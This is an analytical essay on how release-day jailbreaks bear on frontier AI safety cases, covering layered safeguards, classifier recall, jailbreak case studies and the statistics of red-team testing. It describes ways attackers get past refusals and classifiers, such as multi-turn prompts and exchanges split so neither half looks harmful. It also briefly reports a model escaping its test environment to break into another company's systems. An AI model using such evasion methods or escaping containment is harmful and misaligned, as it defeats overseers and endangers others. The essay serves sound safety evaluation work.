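# What Release-Day Jailbreaks Imply for Deployment Safety Cases

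## Safety cases, safeguards and jailbreaks

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model that gets past its developer's measures against misuse. People regularly find jailbreaks for new models within hours or days of release, including models from the largest developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. With each new model, these developers argue that releasing it is safe. Safety engineers call such an argument a safety case and have conventions for writing one. Whether a jailbreak contradicts a safety case depends on exactly what the developer argued.

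### The form of a safety case

Safety cases come from industries such as nuclear energy, aviation and railways. The UK Ministry of Defence's Defence Standard 00-56 defines a safety case as a "structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that makes a "compelling, comprehensible, and valid case that a system is safe" for a particular use in a particular environment. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) quotes this definition in its work on AI.

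The part about use and environment matters more than it may seem to. A company that serves a model from its own computers can change the model or withdraw it next week. Nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded and copied, so a safety case for a downloadable model has to look much further ahead. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, make this point while setting out how a developer might argue that a model poses no unacceptable risk of cyberattacks. In simplified form, one strand of their template runs:

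- Claim: the model does not make attackers meaningfully more dangerous.
- Sub-claim: with the model's help, a technical non-expert still cannot attack critical national infrastructure as well as a cybersecurity apprentice could.
- Evidence: on a set of exercises in finding software flaws, the model scored no higher than an apprentice.

Each step down the list rests on an assumption that the developer has to state. The step from the claim to the sub-claim holds only if the developer has thought of all the important ways an attacker might use the model (a full case would have one sub-claim for each). The step from the sub-claim to the evidence holds only if the exercises resemble real attacks. Goemans and colleagues use "defeater" for a reason a claim might fail despite the evidence for it, and they want developers to write the defeaters into the case.

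They do not define "unacceptable" numerically because they saw no reliable way to test an AI model against a numerical risk threshold. They also treat the acceptable level of risk as a value judgement that someone has to make outside the safety case, taking the model's benefits into account.

### Inability, and what replaces it

The example above is an inability argument: the model could not give serious help even without safeguards. A jailbreak does not weaken this argument, because it only bypasses the safeguards, and the developer has already judged the model too weak to give serious help without them. To refute the argument, a critic would have to show that the tests underestimated the model's capabilities.

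Goemans and colleagues called inability the simplest and best understood argument available, and in 2024 developers mostly relied on it, often without stating it explicitly. The alternative, which Goemans and colleagues call "control", is to concede that the model has the dangerous ability and argue that the safeguards stop attackers from using it. This argument needs different evidence, chiefly the record of a red team, a group whose job is to attack the system before real attackers do. AISI adds that a red team's failure to break a safeguard counts as evidence only if there is good reason to think the team was capable and motivated. A jailbreak is at least a candidate defeater for a control argument.

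Leading developers can no longer use the inability argument in the domains that worry them most, because of how they rate their own models. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's rulebook for dangerous capabilities, requires OpenAI to have "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks before it deploys a model that reaches the "High" level. At the "Critical" level, it also requires safeguards during development. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting its safety rules by August 2026. Whatever the details of those rules, a developer that treats its own model as High, even out of caution, has accepted that there is a risk for safeguards to reduce, so it can't justify the release by arguing that the model is too weak to be dangerous.

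In July 2026 OpenAI treated all three models in its GPT-5.6 family (Sol, Terra and Luna) as High in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the models, still included part of an inability argument, which was that in testing Sol and Terra could find software vulnerabilities and build parts of an attack, but could not carry out a complete attack on a well-defended target unaided. Eight weeks later, OpenAI could no longer make that argument for its newest model, GPT-6 Astra, which it released on September 3 as its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains the rating by saying that Astra can, with the right tools and access, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

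Developers lose the ability to argue from inability one domain at a time. GPT-5.6 stayed below High for AI self-improvement, so OpenAI could still make that argument there. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached High in that domain too, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), in addition to Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology and chemistry. The case for release now relies on safeguards in guarded domains, which are subjects like these for which a developer adds its strongest safeguards.

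### What stands between a request and an answer

Developers stack several safeguards, and GPT-5.6 is a well-documented example. The first safeguard limits what users can do based on their account. Ordinary users get default settings that block some dual-use work (work useful to both defenders and attackers), such as automated hunting for software flaws at scale. Vetted security researchers and life-science organisations can apply for looser settings, but they are still monitored, and the most dangerous kinds of help stay blocked.

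The next safeguard is a set of classifiers, separate AI systems that screen requests and answers. A fast classifier checks only whether a message touches on a guarded domain. If it does, a slower model, which OpenAI calls a safety reasoner, compares the material with a list of threats and blocks responses that fall in the high-risk categories. OpenAI estimates that Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models. Stricter blocking also affects harmless users, and OpenAI offers users whose requests are blocked an easy way to retry on a less capable model.

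The request also has to get past the model itself, which is trained to refuse harmful requests but doesn't always do so. OpenAI tested the models without the classifiers on biology prompts, including some from red-teamers. In the most severe category, Sol responded safely 94.3% of the time, compared with 95.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.5.

If the model starts to answer, more classifiers monitor the output. For Sol and Terra, OpenAI added classifiers that read the model's internal activity while it is writing. When that activity suggests harmful content, the system pauses the output, and a separate check determines whether to block it or let it continue.

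The last layer works after the conversation. Automated systems look for suspicious patterns across many exchanges, such as repeated attempts to chain attacks together, and pass some accounts to human reviewers. OpenAI can then put the user on tighter settings, cut off access to the most advanced capabilities, or ban the account. This layer can stop someone who needs many answers, but it can't take back an answer the user already has.

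One safeguard, filtering training data, falls outside this sequence because it acts before any request is made. *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, an August 2026 survey from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), includes it among current practices. Filtering aims to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. Where it works, it supports an inability argument, because there is less for a jailbreak to release.

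Stacking layers helps most when they fail on different requests, but in OpenAI's own figures some layers appear to fail on the same ones. The company measured recall, the share of dangerous cases that its monitoring system flagged, on a deliberately difficult test set. The right-hand column below adds a calculation of the recall that two checks would reach together if their misses were independent.

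| Domain | Check on the prompt | Check on the answer | Overall | If misses were independent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biology | 87.7% | 89.7% | 94.8% | 98.7% |
| Cybersecurity | 74.9% | 79.8% | 80.6% | 94.9% |

If the two checks failed independently, their combined catch rate for cybersecurity would be 1 − (0.251 × 0.202), or about 0.949. The reported figure is far lower. If "overall" counts a case as caught when either check flags it, which is the natural reading, then checking the prompt as well as the answer added less than one percentage point. These figures don't measure the miss rate in ordinary use, because OpenAI chose hard cases, but they do show that multiplying the layers' failure rates together is not a reliable way to estimate risk. In biology, OpenAI trains the model's refusals separately from the classifiers so that the two are less likely to share blind spots.

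### What a jailbreak gets past

The typical jailbreak defeats refusal training. For one set of tests, OpenAI defines jailbreaks as adversarial prompts "designed to circumvent model refusal training", and it runs those tests on the model without the full set of production safeguards. The word is also used more widely for getting past any safeguard, which causes a lot of confusion. A screenshot of a new model answering a question it should have declined is good evidence that refusal training failed. Whether the classifiers failed too depends on the subject, because the strongest ones may not be designed to detect anything outside the guarded domains. Within those domains, the same technique would still have to get an answer past the output checks, and the account would still face review afterwards.

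Developers worry most about universal jailbreaks, which OpenAI describes as jailbreaks that work across many different prohibited requests without a redesign for each. Each study sets its own threshold for "many". For GPT-5.6, OpenAI asked outside red teams for attacks that produced forbidden output on multiple examples, then tried the successful ones on longer tasks.

The focus is on universal jailbreaks because serious misuse takes more than one answer. OpenAI says that meaningful help with hacking takes dozens to hundreds of turns, and that the effort would rise "exponentially" for an attacker who needed a new jailbreak for each turn. That holds only if failed attempts have consequences, such as bans. Suppose each turn gets through 95% of the time. If a single block ends the attempt, the chance of completing a hundred turns is 0.95 to the hundredth power, or about 0.6%. If the attacker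 can retry after a block, each turn takes a little over one try on average, so the effort grows only in proportion to the number of turns. A universal jailbreak spares the attacker most of this effort.

A jailbreak may also leave the quality of the model's work almost unchanged. OpenAI took the best universal jailbreak from its automated search and ran it on CyberGym, a benchmark of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking off, the model solved 83.0% of the tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it. With blocking on, the attack succeeded on 10.0% of tasks at first, and on none after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards.

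The zero applies to that one attack. AISI also tested GPT-5.6 before release and found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round, often within hours. Its testers could see the safety reasoner's chain of thought and the classifiers' verdicts, which real attackers cannot, so their times don't directly show how long an outsider would need. OpenAI worked to reproduce and fix the specific jailbreaks, but AISI expects further testing to turn up similar ones. OpenAI thinks some universal jailbreaks are likely to exist for any model, and its stated aim is that finding one should take an attacker "considerable time and effort". A safety case built on that aim depends on how much effort a jailbreak takes, so a jailbreak's existence alone doesn't contradict it.

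### Who uses safety cases

Developers have adopted the idea of safety cases faster than they have fully put it into practice. In 2024 AISI pointed to two developers that had written safety cases into their plans. Anthropic had sketched a requirement for "affirmative cases" for more capable models, and one of Google DeepMind's levels of deployment protection called for a safety case validated by a red team. AISI thought at the time that nobody could yet write a full safety case for models much more advanced than those of 2024.

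OpenAI adopted the term later, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), which argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and feedback. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and conceded that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power would be hard. The guidelines cover training runs and misaligned models, not misuse by the public.

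OpenAI's process for release decisions does part of the job of a safety case. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes two internal documents, a Capabilities Report on whether a model has crossed a danger threshold and a Safeguards Report on how well the protections work. An internal Safety Advisory Group reads both, judges the remaining risk and advises the company's leadership on whether to deploy. The public gets the system card, which contains much of the evidence but doesn't lay out the claims and assumptions one by one as a safety case would, so outsiders have to reconstruct the argument themselves.

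In November 2026 OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, a fuller account of its approach. It divides a model's life into research, staff use and external release, and both the model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each move to the next stage. Much of it responds to an incident in July, when an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The misuse safeguards for public release are largely the layers already described. The most detailed press account, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), adds that OpenAI's investigators, both AI agents and people, can link evidence across several accounts, and that the company counts its vetted-access programmes as a safeguard because they limit what attackers can reach. EconoTimes reported that outside parties test the most capable models and their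 protections against misuse, and OpenAI acknowledged that its stricter evidence requirements slow releases. The company had already kept some models from release, GPT-6.1 Astra among them, because they did not yet meet its safety standards.

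## What release-day jailbreaks have shown

### The record since 2024

OpenAI released GPT-4o, then its most capable model, on May 13, 2024. About four hours later, a pseudonymous jailbreaker called Pliny the Prompter posted a prompt on X that got around the model's restrictions. VentureBeat (2024) reported that anyone could paste the prompt into ChatGPT, which would then write explicit song lyrics or try to diagnose a patient from an X-ray. OpenAI didn't dispute the jailbreak in that report, and it patched the prompt, though Pliny said that no such patch had ever fully worked. An amateur X-ray reading was not evidence against the inability arguments that developers mostly relied on at the time.

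In early August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-OSS-120b and GPT-OSS-20b, two open-weight models that anyone can download and run. Pliny the Liberator announced a jailbreak on August 6. Gülen (2025), in *New OpenAI models are jailbreaked on day 1*, reported that it came within hours of the release and that Pliny had been jailbreaking nearly every major OpenAI release within hours or days for about a year and a half. Screenshots of the jailbreak showed instructions for making methamphetamine, Molotov cocktails, malware and the nerve agent VX.

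However, OpenAI had based the release on an inability argument, not on the models' refusals. It had first given the larger model "worst-case fine-tuning" in biology and cybersecurity, extra training to make it as dangerous as possible, and its Safety Advisory Group had concluded that the models stayed below the company's high-risk thresholds. Bypassing the models' refusals doesn't refute that argument. The VX instructions would be evidence against it if a chemist found them correct and hard to obtain elsewhere, but Gülen reports no such check and no reply from OpenAI.

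OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, and researchers at the security company NeuralTrust jailbroke it within 24 hours. Çelebi (2025) reports in *Prompts behind the day one GPT-5 jailbreak* that they got instructions for a Molotov cocktail in only three turns, and that the same method had worked on earlier GPT models, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok-4. NeuralTrust argued that the method gets past both the model's own refusals and filters that screen each message in isolation. Five days after the release, OpenAI had not replied to NeuralTrust or to a request for comment.

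Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) described it as the first model of Anthropic's powerful Mythos class available to the general public, with safeguards to keep everyday users from hacking infrastructure or asking about sensitive biology. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, only to a small group of vetted defenders. Fable 5's classifiers screened for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities into another model. When a classifier fired, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. Anthropic estimated that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*.

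Shortly after the launch Pliny claimed to have "liberated" Fable 5. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reported that Pliny had posted screenshots of answers on cybersecurity, chemistry, psychological manipulation and explosives, together with what was allegedly the model's system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model. Separately, the security vendor 0DIN ran its whole catalogue of known jailbreaks against Fable 5 and found that eleven of them worked on the first day, without any new research. Anthropic denied that Pliny had jailbroken the model's safety systems at all. (It suspended Fable 5 on June 12 for a different reason, a US government order that followed a report by Amazon researchers.)

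The record for autumn 2026 is thinner, and most of it comes from OpenAI. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, it described the model as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, including in long exchanges. It cited offline tests, retests of jailbreaks from earlier rounds, and attacks by internal and external red teams. No release-day jailbreak of Astra seems to be as well documented as the earlier ones, but this is weak evidence of robustness, since anyone who had a working jailbreak in a guarded domain and meant to use it would keep quiet about it.

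In November OpenAI reported a decline in jailbreak resistance that it had found itself, without an outsider having to publicize it. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the company as saying that it adjusted both new models' refusal boundaries for high-risk requests "after observing regressions in jailbreak resistance". Mowshowitz gave OpenAI credit for reporting the problem plainly but judged that the adjustment had only partly fixed it.

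### Why a system card and a screenshot can disagree

A new model's system card may give the impression that the model is very hard to break, even when someone on X has broken it the same day. Xander Davies, whose team at AISI attacks models in cooperation with most of the leading developers, explains in *State of Jailbreaks* (2025) that developers put dedicated work into a narrow set of requests, such as those about biological misuse, and much less into everything else. On the same model, his team needed hours to break the safeguards on biological misuse but minutes for other kinds of harmful request. The strong results that a system card reports on the narrow set can therefore be accurate even when people on social media truthfully report that the model produced something toxic.

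Davies's team looks for universal jailbreaks that return accurate information throughout, whereas someone posting on X needs only one shocking answer, whether or not it is correct.

None of this makes the guarded domains safe, since Davies also said that his team had jailbroken every model it had ever tried to test. People who see a Molotov cocktail recipe and infer that somebody could also break the biology safeguards are therefore probably right. But the recipe is poor evidence for that, because it came from a domain that the developer had barely defended and gives almost no information about how much work it would take to break the defended ones.

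### From a jailbreak to a failed safety case

When a safety case rests on safeguards, a critic who wants to go from "jailbroken on day one" to "the safety case has failed" needs four more facts:

- The output came from a guarded domain.
- The output was accurate, and useful to someone planning harm.
- The method works across the many requests that a real attack needs.
- Nobody detected the user and stopped them in time.

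It can be hard to tell from an output's topic whether it came from a guarded domain. After Fable 5 returned to the market in July, Anthropic published a list of what the model's cyber classifiers should and shouldn't block. They should block everything in a prohibited category, which includes writing ransomware and sabotaging power or water systems. For now they should also block high-risk work that security professionals do legitimately, such as developing exploits. They block low-risk work some of the time, and they aren't supposed to block benign work at all, such as debugging or asking about historical vulnerabilities. A screenshot of Fable 5 discussing a famous old software flaw therefore shows the model doing something it is allowed to do, even though the topic is cybersecurity. Anthropic also treats leaks of the system prompt as irrelevant to cybersecurity, and publishes its system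 prompts itself.

A jailbreak's usefulness depends on what the attacker could have done without it. In the same document, Anthropic proposed a scale for rating cyber jailbreaks from 0 to 4. The first criterion is "capability gain", meaning how much more an attacker can do with the jailbreak than with tools already available. A jailbreak with no capability gain is rated 0 without further scoring. Unreliable output lowers the gain, because an attacker who has to pick the few working answers out of many bad ones needs the expertise that the model was supposed to provide.

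Anthropic illustrates the moving baseline with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell at that time would have rated as severe, because Anthropic assumes no other tool could have found it then. The same jailbreak would rate zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. Safety researchers use the term marginal risk for the risk that a release adds to what other available models and tools already allow.

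The requirement that a method work across many requests has an exception, because some single answers are dangerous enough by themselves. Under Anthropic's proposal, a narrow or unreliable jailbreak can still get a higher rating if, for example, it turns up a new and critical flaw in widely used software. Breadth matters much more for a plan with dozens of steps, such as making a biological weapon. The weight a critic can put on one answer therefore depends on the threat the safety case describes.

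Detection is the hardest of the four facts for an outsider to establish. Pliny told VentureBeat in 2024 that providers had sent several warnings but never imposed a ban. Pliny thought that most companies regarded public red-teaming as a service to them. If so, they had noticed the jailbreaks and chosen not to impose a ban, so the lack of one does not show that monitoring failed. The way providers treat a well-known jailbreaker is also poor evidence of how they would treat a stranger asking the same questions about pathogens.

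Anthropic's scale has no score for detection. Its two remaining scores cover how much effort it takes to turn a known jailbreak into a working attack and how easily an attacker could find the technique. A prompt posted on X gets the highest score for availability, which affects how quickly misuse could spread but not whether the output is useful.

### The checklist applied to GPT-5 and Fable 5

NeuralTrust's jailbreak of GPT-5 produced instructions for making a Molotov cocktail. That is a weapon, but OpenAI keeps its strongest safeguards for subjects like biological weapons, so the jailbreak doesn't show that those safeguards failed. People were also making petrol bombs long before computers existed. Çelebi's account doesn't mention anyone checking the instructions for accuracy, though checking would hardly matter for such a simple weapon.

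NeuralTrust showed that one method worked on models from three companies, which is a serious finding about the industry's refusal training. But OpenAI's safety case depends on whether the method works across tasks, so that it could take a GPT-5 user through the successive steps of a biological attack while classifiers check the answers. A three-turn conversation on another subject can't settle that, and it gives account monitoring very little to detect. OpenAI could accept everything NeuralTrust reported and still defend the release.

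Pliny's claim about Fable 5 is harder to dismiss because the classifiers covered both of its subjects, cybersecurity and chemistry. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic replied that a real jailbreak would have to get past the core safeguards and give meaningful help with something like a bioweapon or a sophisticated cyberattack. In Anthropic's view, Pliny had only coaxed the model into continuing after it had refused, which leaves the separate classifiers running. The company examined the examples and said that Fable 5 had not produced some of them and that the others contained general information that was already public.

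Some of the answers may have come from Opus 4.8 after a classifier fired. That would fit Anthropic's statement and mean that the safeguard worked on those requests, but SecurityWeek doesn't report that Anthropic offered this explanation. Pliny claims to have extracted sensitive material, and Anthropic claims that the material was harmless. Neither account includes an independent chemist's or security expert's assessment of how useful the material was.

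Pliny also didn't show that the method would support a whole attack, because the screenshots covered four unrelated subjects rather than a long series of answers on one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on June 30, stated that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak for the model, but that result was provisional. Expert Insights' *Anthropic Releases Frontier Mythos Model* noted at the launch that outside researchers in a bug bounty, a programme that pays people to find flaws, had found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours, but that AISI had made early progress toward one.

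Anthropic told SecurityWeek that it had reviewed recent usage more widely and found no sign that anybody had got around the safeguards to produce dangerous content. The DeepLearning.AI article *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* explains that Anthropic keeps all Fable 5 prompts and outputs for 30 days, which gave it material to review. The review makes a large undetected breach less likely but doesn't rule one out, because reviewers can only find what they recognise. A disguise that fools a classifier during a conversation might also fool an automated search a week later.

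Pliny's evidence therefore doesn't refute Anthropic's safety case. Part of the reason is that the missing evidence is in Anthropic's hands.

### Who decides what counts as a jailbreak

Daily Security Review's *Anthropic Disputes Jailbreak Claim Against Claude Fable 5* traces the argument to a difference in how people define "jailbreak", which comes up with every major release. Developers tend to reserve the word for a complete and reliable bypass of all safety filters. Security researchers often use it for any method that gets a model to produce what its developer meant to restrict. If Pliny's screenshots are genuine, Fable 5 was jailbroken in the researchers' sense, but nobody has shown the complete and reliable bypass that Anthropic means by the word.

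Some experienced observers side with the researchers. *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026), a very short post on security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security, described Fable 5 as having guardrails to ensure that nobody could use it to create cyberattacks, but "that restriction was bypassed within days." The post doesn't discuss whether the output would have helped an attacker, so it doesn't show that the safety case failed. It does fairly describe how a promise that nobody could misuse the model in this way would fail. Anthropic had been more careful than that, acknowledging at launch that making any model fully robust to jailbreaks is probably impossible.

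A better objection from critics is that a developer shouldn't judge what counts as a jailbreak of its own product. Anthropic chose the definition, inspected the screenshots, searched the logs and announced the conclusion, all while selling a new flagship model. It later placed all the reported Fable 5 jailbreaks in a "minor" category. Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin, and it considers a jailbreak minor if it unblocks requests within that margin but not the dangerous ones beyond it. The margin is sensible, but unless outsiders know beforehand where it ends, a developer can describe almost any embarrassing jailbreak as minor. Anthropic didn't publish its detailed list of what the cyber classifiers cover until after the dispute.

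The objection is stronger against Anthropic's findings of fact than against its definition. Anyone can examine the definition, and it holds up reasonably well, because breaking one of a system's several layers doesn't break the whole system. But nobody outside the company can check its statements that another model wrote some of the answers and that the usage logs were clean. Daily Security Review noted that neither the details of Pliny's method nor those of Anthropic's objections were fully public at the time. Pliny couldn't have settled the matter by publishing more, because proving a serious break in chemistry would take a screenshot that nobody should post. The public evidence will therefore always look milder than the worst that a jailbreak can do.

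An independent body that can see both the outputs and the logs could resolve such disputes. AISI has done some of this work before releases, and it made early progress toward a universal jailbreak, a less favorable result than the bug bounty's. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also tested Fable 5's safeguards and, according to Anthropic, found them extraordinarily strong. Neither body's testing settles the dispute over Pliny's screenshots.

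Anthropic concedes that the industry has no agreed way to describe how severe a jailbreak is, and it is drafting its scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Under the draft, reviewers may raise the rating that the four scores produce but may never lower it, which limits a developer's room to play down a finding. But for now Anthropic assigns the four scores itself, since it invites researchers to submit jailbreaks of Fable 5 through the bug-bounty platform HackerOne "for our review".

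### Refusal training on its own

The jailbreaks refute any claim that refusal training alone prevents misuse. People got past the refusals of GPT-4o, the GPT-OSS models, GPT-5 and Fable 5 within hours or days of release, and 0DIN's tests of Fable 5 did so with methods that were already catalogued. Anthropic doesn't contest the point. It defended itself against Pliny by saying that users can talk nearly any large language model out of a refusal, and that everyone in the field has long known this. Developers also can't count on refusals getting steadily stronger, as OpenAI found with GPT-6.2.

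Pliny's experience also suggests that the other layers matter. In 2024, Pliny said the hardest models to break were those that accept only limited kinds of input, such as voice, and those with a strict content filter that wipes the whole conversation, such as Microsoft's Copilot. Pliny counted GPT-4o among the easiest.

A developer that releases a model's weights can't rely on those other layers. It can't ban people who download the model, and they can remove any guardrails. If such a model had dangerous abilities and refusal training were the only safeguard, these jailbreaks would be enough to defeat the argument for releasing it. This is why OpenAI needed its inability argument for the GPT-OSS models, and Pliny's screenshots did not refute it.

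Models that run on a developer's own servers have a similar gap outside the guarded domains, where refusals are the main safeguard. The developer has to assume that a determined user will get answers about Molotov cocktails, methamphetamine and much of the other material in release-day jailbreak posts. It then has to justify release by arguing that those answers add little to what the user could find elsewhere.

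## Why safeguards that held in testing break soon after release

In the guarded domains, developers pay people to attack the full set of safeguards before release, and many of these tests end without a universal jailbreak. Anthropic's outside bug bounty for Fable 5 produced none in more than 1,000 hours. Even if the testers were excellent, this is weaker evidence than it seems that the safeguards will hold, because the public can spend far more hours attacking them.

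### What 1,000 quiet hours rule out

Suppose testers find breaks at a constant average rate of r per hour. The number of breaks they find in n hours then follows the Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare, independent events. The chance of finding none is e^(−rn).

A high r would make a test with no breaks unlikely, and the usual convention is to rule out any r that would make it less than 5% likely. Setting e^(−rn) equal to 0.05 gives rn = ln 20, or about 3, so the 95% upper bound on r is about 3/n breaks per hour. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

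If testers find no breaks in 1,000 hours, the upper bound on the break rate is three per 1,000 hours. If the public then spends 10,000 hours trying, the expected number of breaks could be as high as 30. A popular model with 100 million users would reach 10,000 hours if just 1,000 of them, or one in 100,000, each tried for ten hours.

A developer might want to show that the public will probably find no breaks in those 10,000 hours, with an expected number of, say, 0.05. The rate would then have to be below 0.000005 breaks per hour. Showing this would take about 600,000 hours of testing in which no one breaks the safeguards, equivalent to 300 people attacking the model full time for a year.

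Thirty is an upper bound, and the true rate could be far lower or even zero. But even at a much lower rate, testers can find nothing and someone else can find a break after release. Suppose there is exactly one break to find in 11,000 hours of effort, it is equally likely to turn up in any hour, and testers do the first 1,000 hours. They have a one in eleven chance of finding it. Anthropic wants itself and its partners to find major jailbreaks before malicious actors do, and under these assumptions their chance of being first equals their share of the total effort.

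More testing lowers the ceiling in proportion. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the US government, AISI, private organisations and internal teams together spent thousands of hours testing the safeguards before launch without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic still thought it likely that somebody would eventually find one. If the total was 5,000 hours, the ceiling falls from 30 breaks to six.

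### How a crowd shortens the wait

The same model gives the time to the first break. If one attacker needs m hours on average, N attackers working independently get their first success after m/N hours on average, because their individual rates of 1/m per hour add up to N/m. A safeguard that takes one attacker an average of 1,000 hours to break lasts an average of two hours against 500 attackers who all start at once, and has a 5% chance of lasting six.

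How long a safeguard survives after release therefore depends as much on how many people attack it as on how strong it is. A famous model may be broken on its first day, while an obscure one with worse protection survives for months because hardly anybody tries. Growth in the number of attackers can also hide real improvement. Davies compared two models released six months apart. His team broke the first in about ten minutes, using a public attack it already knew, and needed more than seven hours for the second, roughly a fortyfold improvement. If the number of equally capable attackers had also grown fortyfold, the time from release to first break would not have changed.

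Outside the guarded domains, the number of attackers hardly matters, because one is enough when an attack takes a skilled person ten minutes. The m/N argument is more useful for guarded domains, where an attack takes long enough for the number of attackers to matter.

It does assume that an attacker's first hour is as productive as the hundredth. If an attacker has to spend 30 hours learning about the system before breaking it, a crowd of any size can't break it in two hours.

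### Constitutional classifiers in private and in public

Anthropic has tested one family of safeguards, its constitutional classifiers, both ways. These classifiers learn from examples that a language model writes using a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden content. In the first version, one classifier checked the user's prompt, and another monitored the answer as the model wrote it and could stop the model partway.

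*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes the private test, in which Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype. About 183 of them took an active part over two months. To earn a reward of up to $15,000, they had to get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give.

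Sharma and colleagues estimate from usage logs that the participants spent 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). None of the 113 reports the participants submitted answered all ten questions by getting past the classifiers.

One report at first appeared to succeed, but it depended on a bug that let the system keep sending text after a classifier had flagged it. Sharma and colleagues excluded the report because the classifier had worked. That makes sense in a test of classifiers, but an attacker could still have used the bug. Counting it as a break would raise the upper bound from about 3/n to 4.7/n.

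The prototype was also far too strict for a product: it would have refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai.

The public challenge ran from February 3 to 10, 2025, with eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of effort. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh. Anthropic judged that one of them had a universal jailbreak. It called a second jailbreak borderline, because the participant had to supply parts of one answer and adapt the method for some other questions. The other two got detailed answers to all eight questions, but their methods did not meet the contest's definition of universal.

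The private test probably involved more hours of effort than the public one, although the safeguards held for two months in private and failed within a week in public. If the private testers spent 4,720 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, the upper bound on the rate allows 2.4 in the public test's 3,700 hours. The public found one, or two counting the borderline case. If a single break was equally likely to come in any of the combined 8,420 hours, it had a 44% chance of coming in the public test. This comparison is rough because the two tests used different questions and gave participants different feedback, but the result can be explained without assuming that the public participants were cleverer than the invited testers.

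The timing fits the simple model less well. Participants together spent about 925 hours for each person who passed all eight levels of the challenge. They averaged 530 hours a day, so the first success should have come on the second day. All four came in the last two of the seven days, and the chance of that would be under 1% if successes fell at random across the week.

Participants probably learned as they went. Anthropic also announced prizes of $10,000 and $20,000 two days into the challenge, which may have attracted more serious effort towards the end. If attackers have to learn a system before they can break it, a safeguard gets some days of protection that m/N does not count.

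### The systems that followed

Anthropic kept paying people to attack later versions of its classifiers. In *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, it offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of unreleased classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of four designs, the first of which guarded the same model.

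The first design checked prompts and answers separately, and attackers learned to write exchanges in which neither half looked dangerous alone. Anthropic replaced it with an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the prompt. This worked better but used about 50% more compute, so the next design screened everything with a classifier that needed little compute and sent only suspicious exchanges to one that needed more. In the production version, the first screen is a probe, a very simple classifier that reads the guarded model's internal activity. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports roughly 1% extra compute and a refusal rate of 0.05% in a month of real traffic.

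In the table, an attack counts as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of eight test questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. A universal jailbreak had to get answers to all eight.

| Design | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Universal jailbreaks in the bounty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate prompt and answer checks | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
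| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| Two-stage exchange classifiers | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
| Production version, with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

The people who found the four universal jailbreaks of the first design reported spending 27 hours each on average, and the one for the exchange classifier took 100 hours. These figures can't be used as m in the m/N formula because they leave out the time spent by everyone who tried and failed. In the 2025 public challenge, the winning team worked for a week at most, while all participants together spent 3,700 hours to produce one universal jailbreak. The time spent by those who succeed and the total time spent by everyone who tries can differ by a factor of a hundred.

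The production version had the lowest rate of high-risk vulnerabilities, at 0.005 per thousand attempts, compared with 0.019 for the first design. But testers found only one such vulnerability in the production version, and they would have found one or none about 12% of the time even if it had been no better than the first design. Cunningham and colleagues had also replaced half of the questions and changed the rewards by then, which makes the comparison less exact. The improvement is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

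Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the production version without finding a universal jailbreak. By the rule of three, the public could still find an average of up to 17 in 10,000 hours.

### Whose hours count

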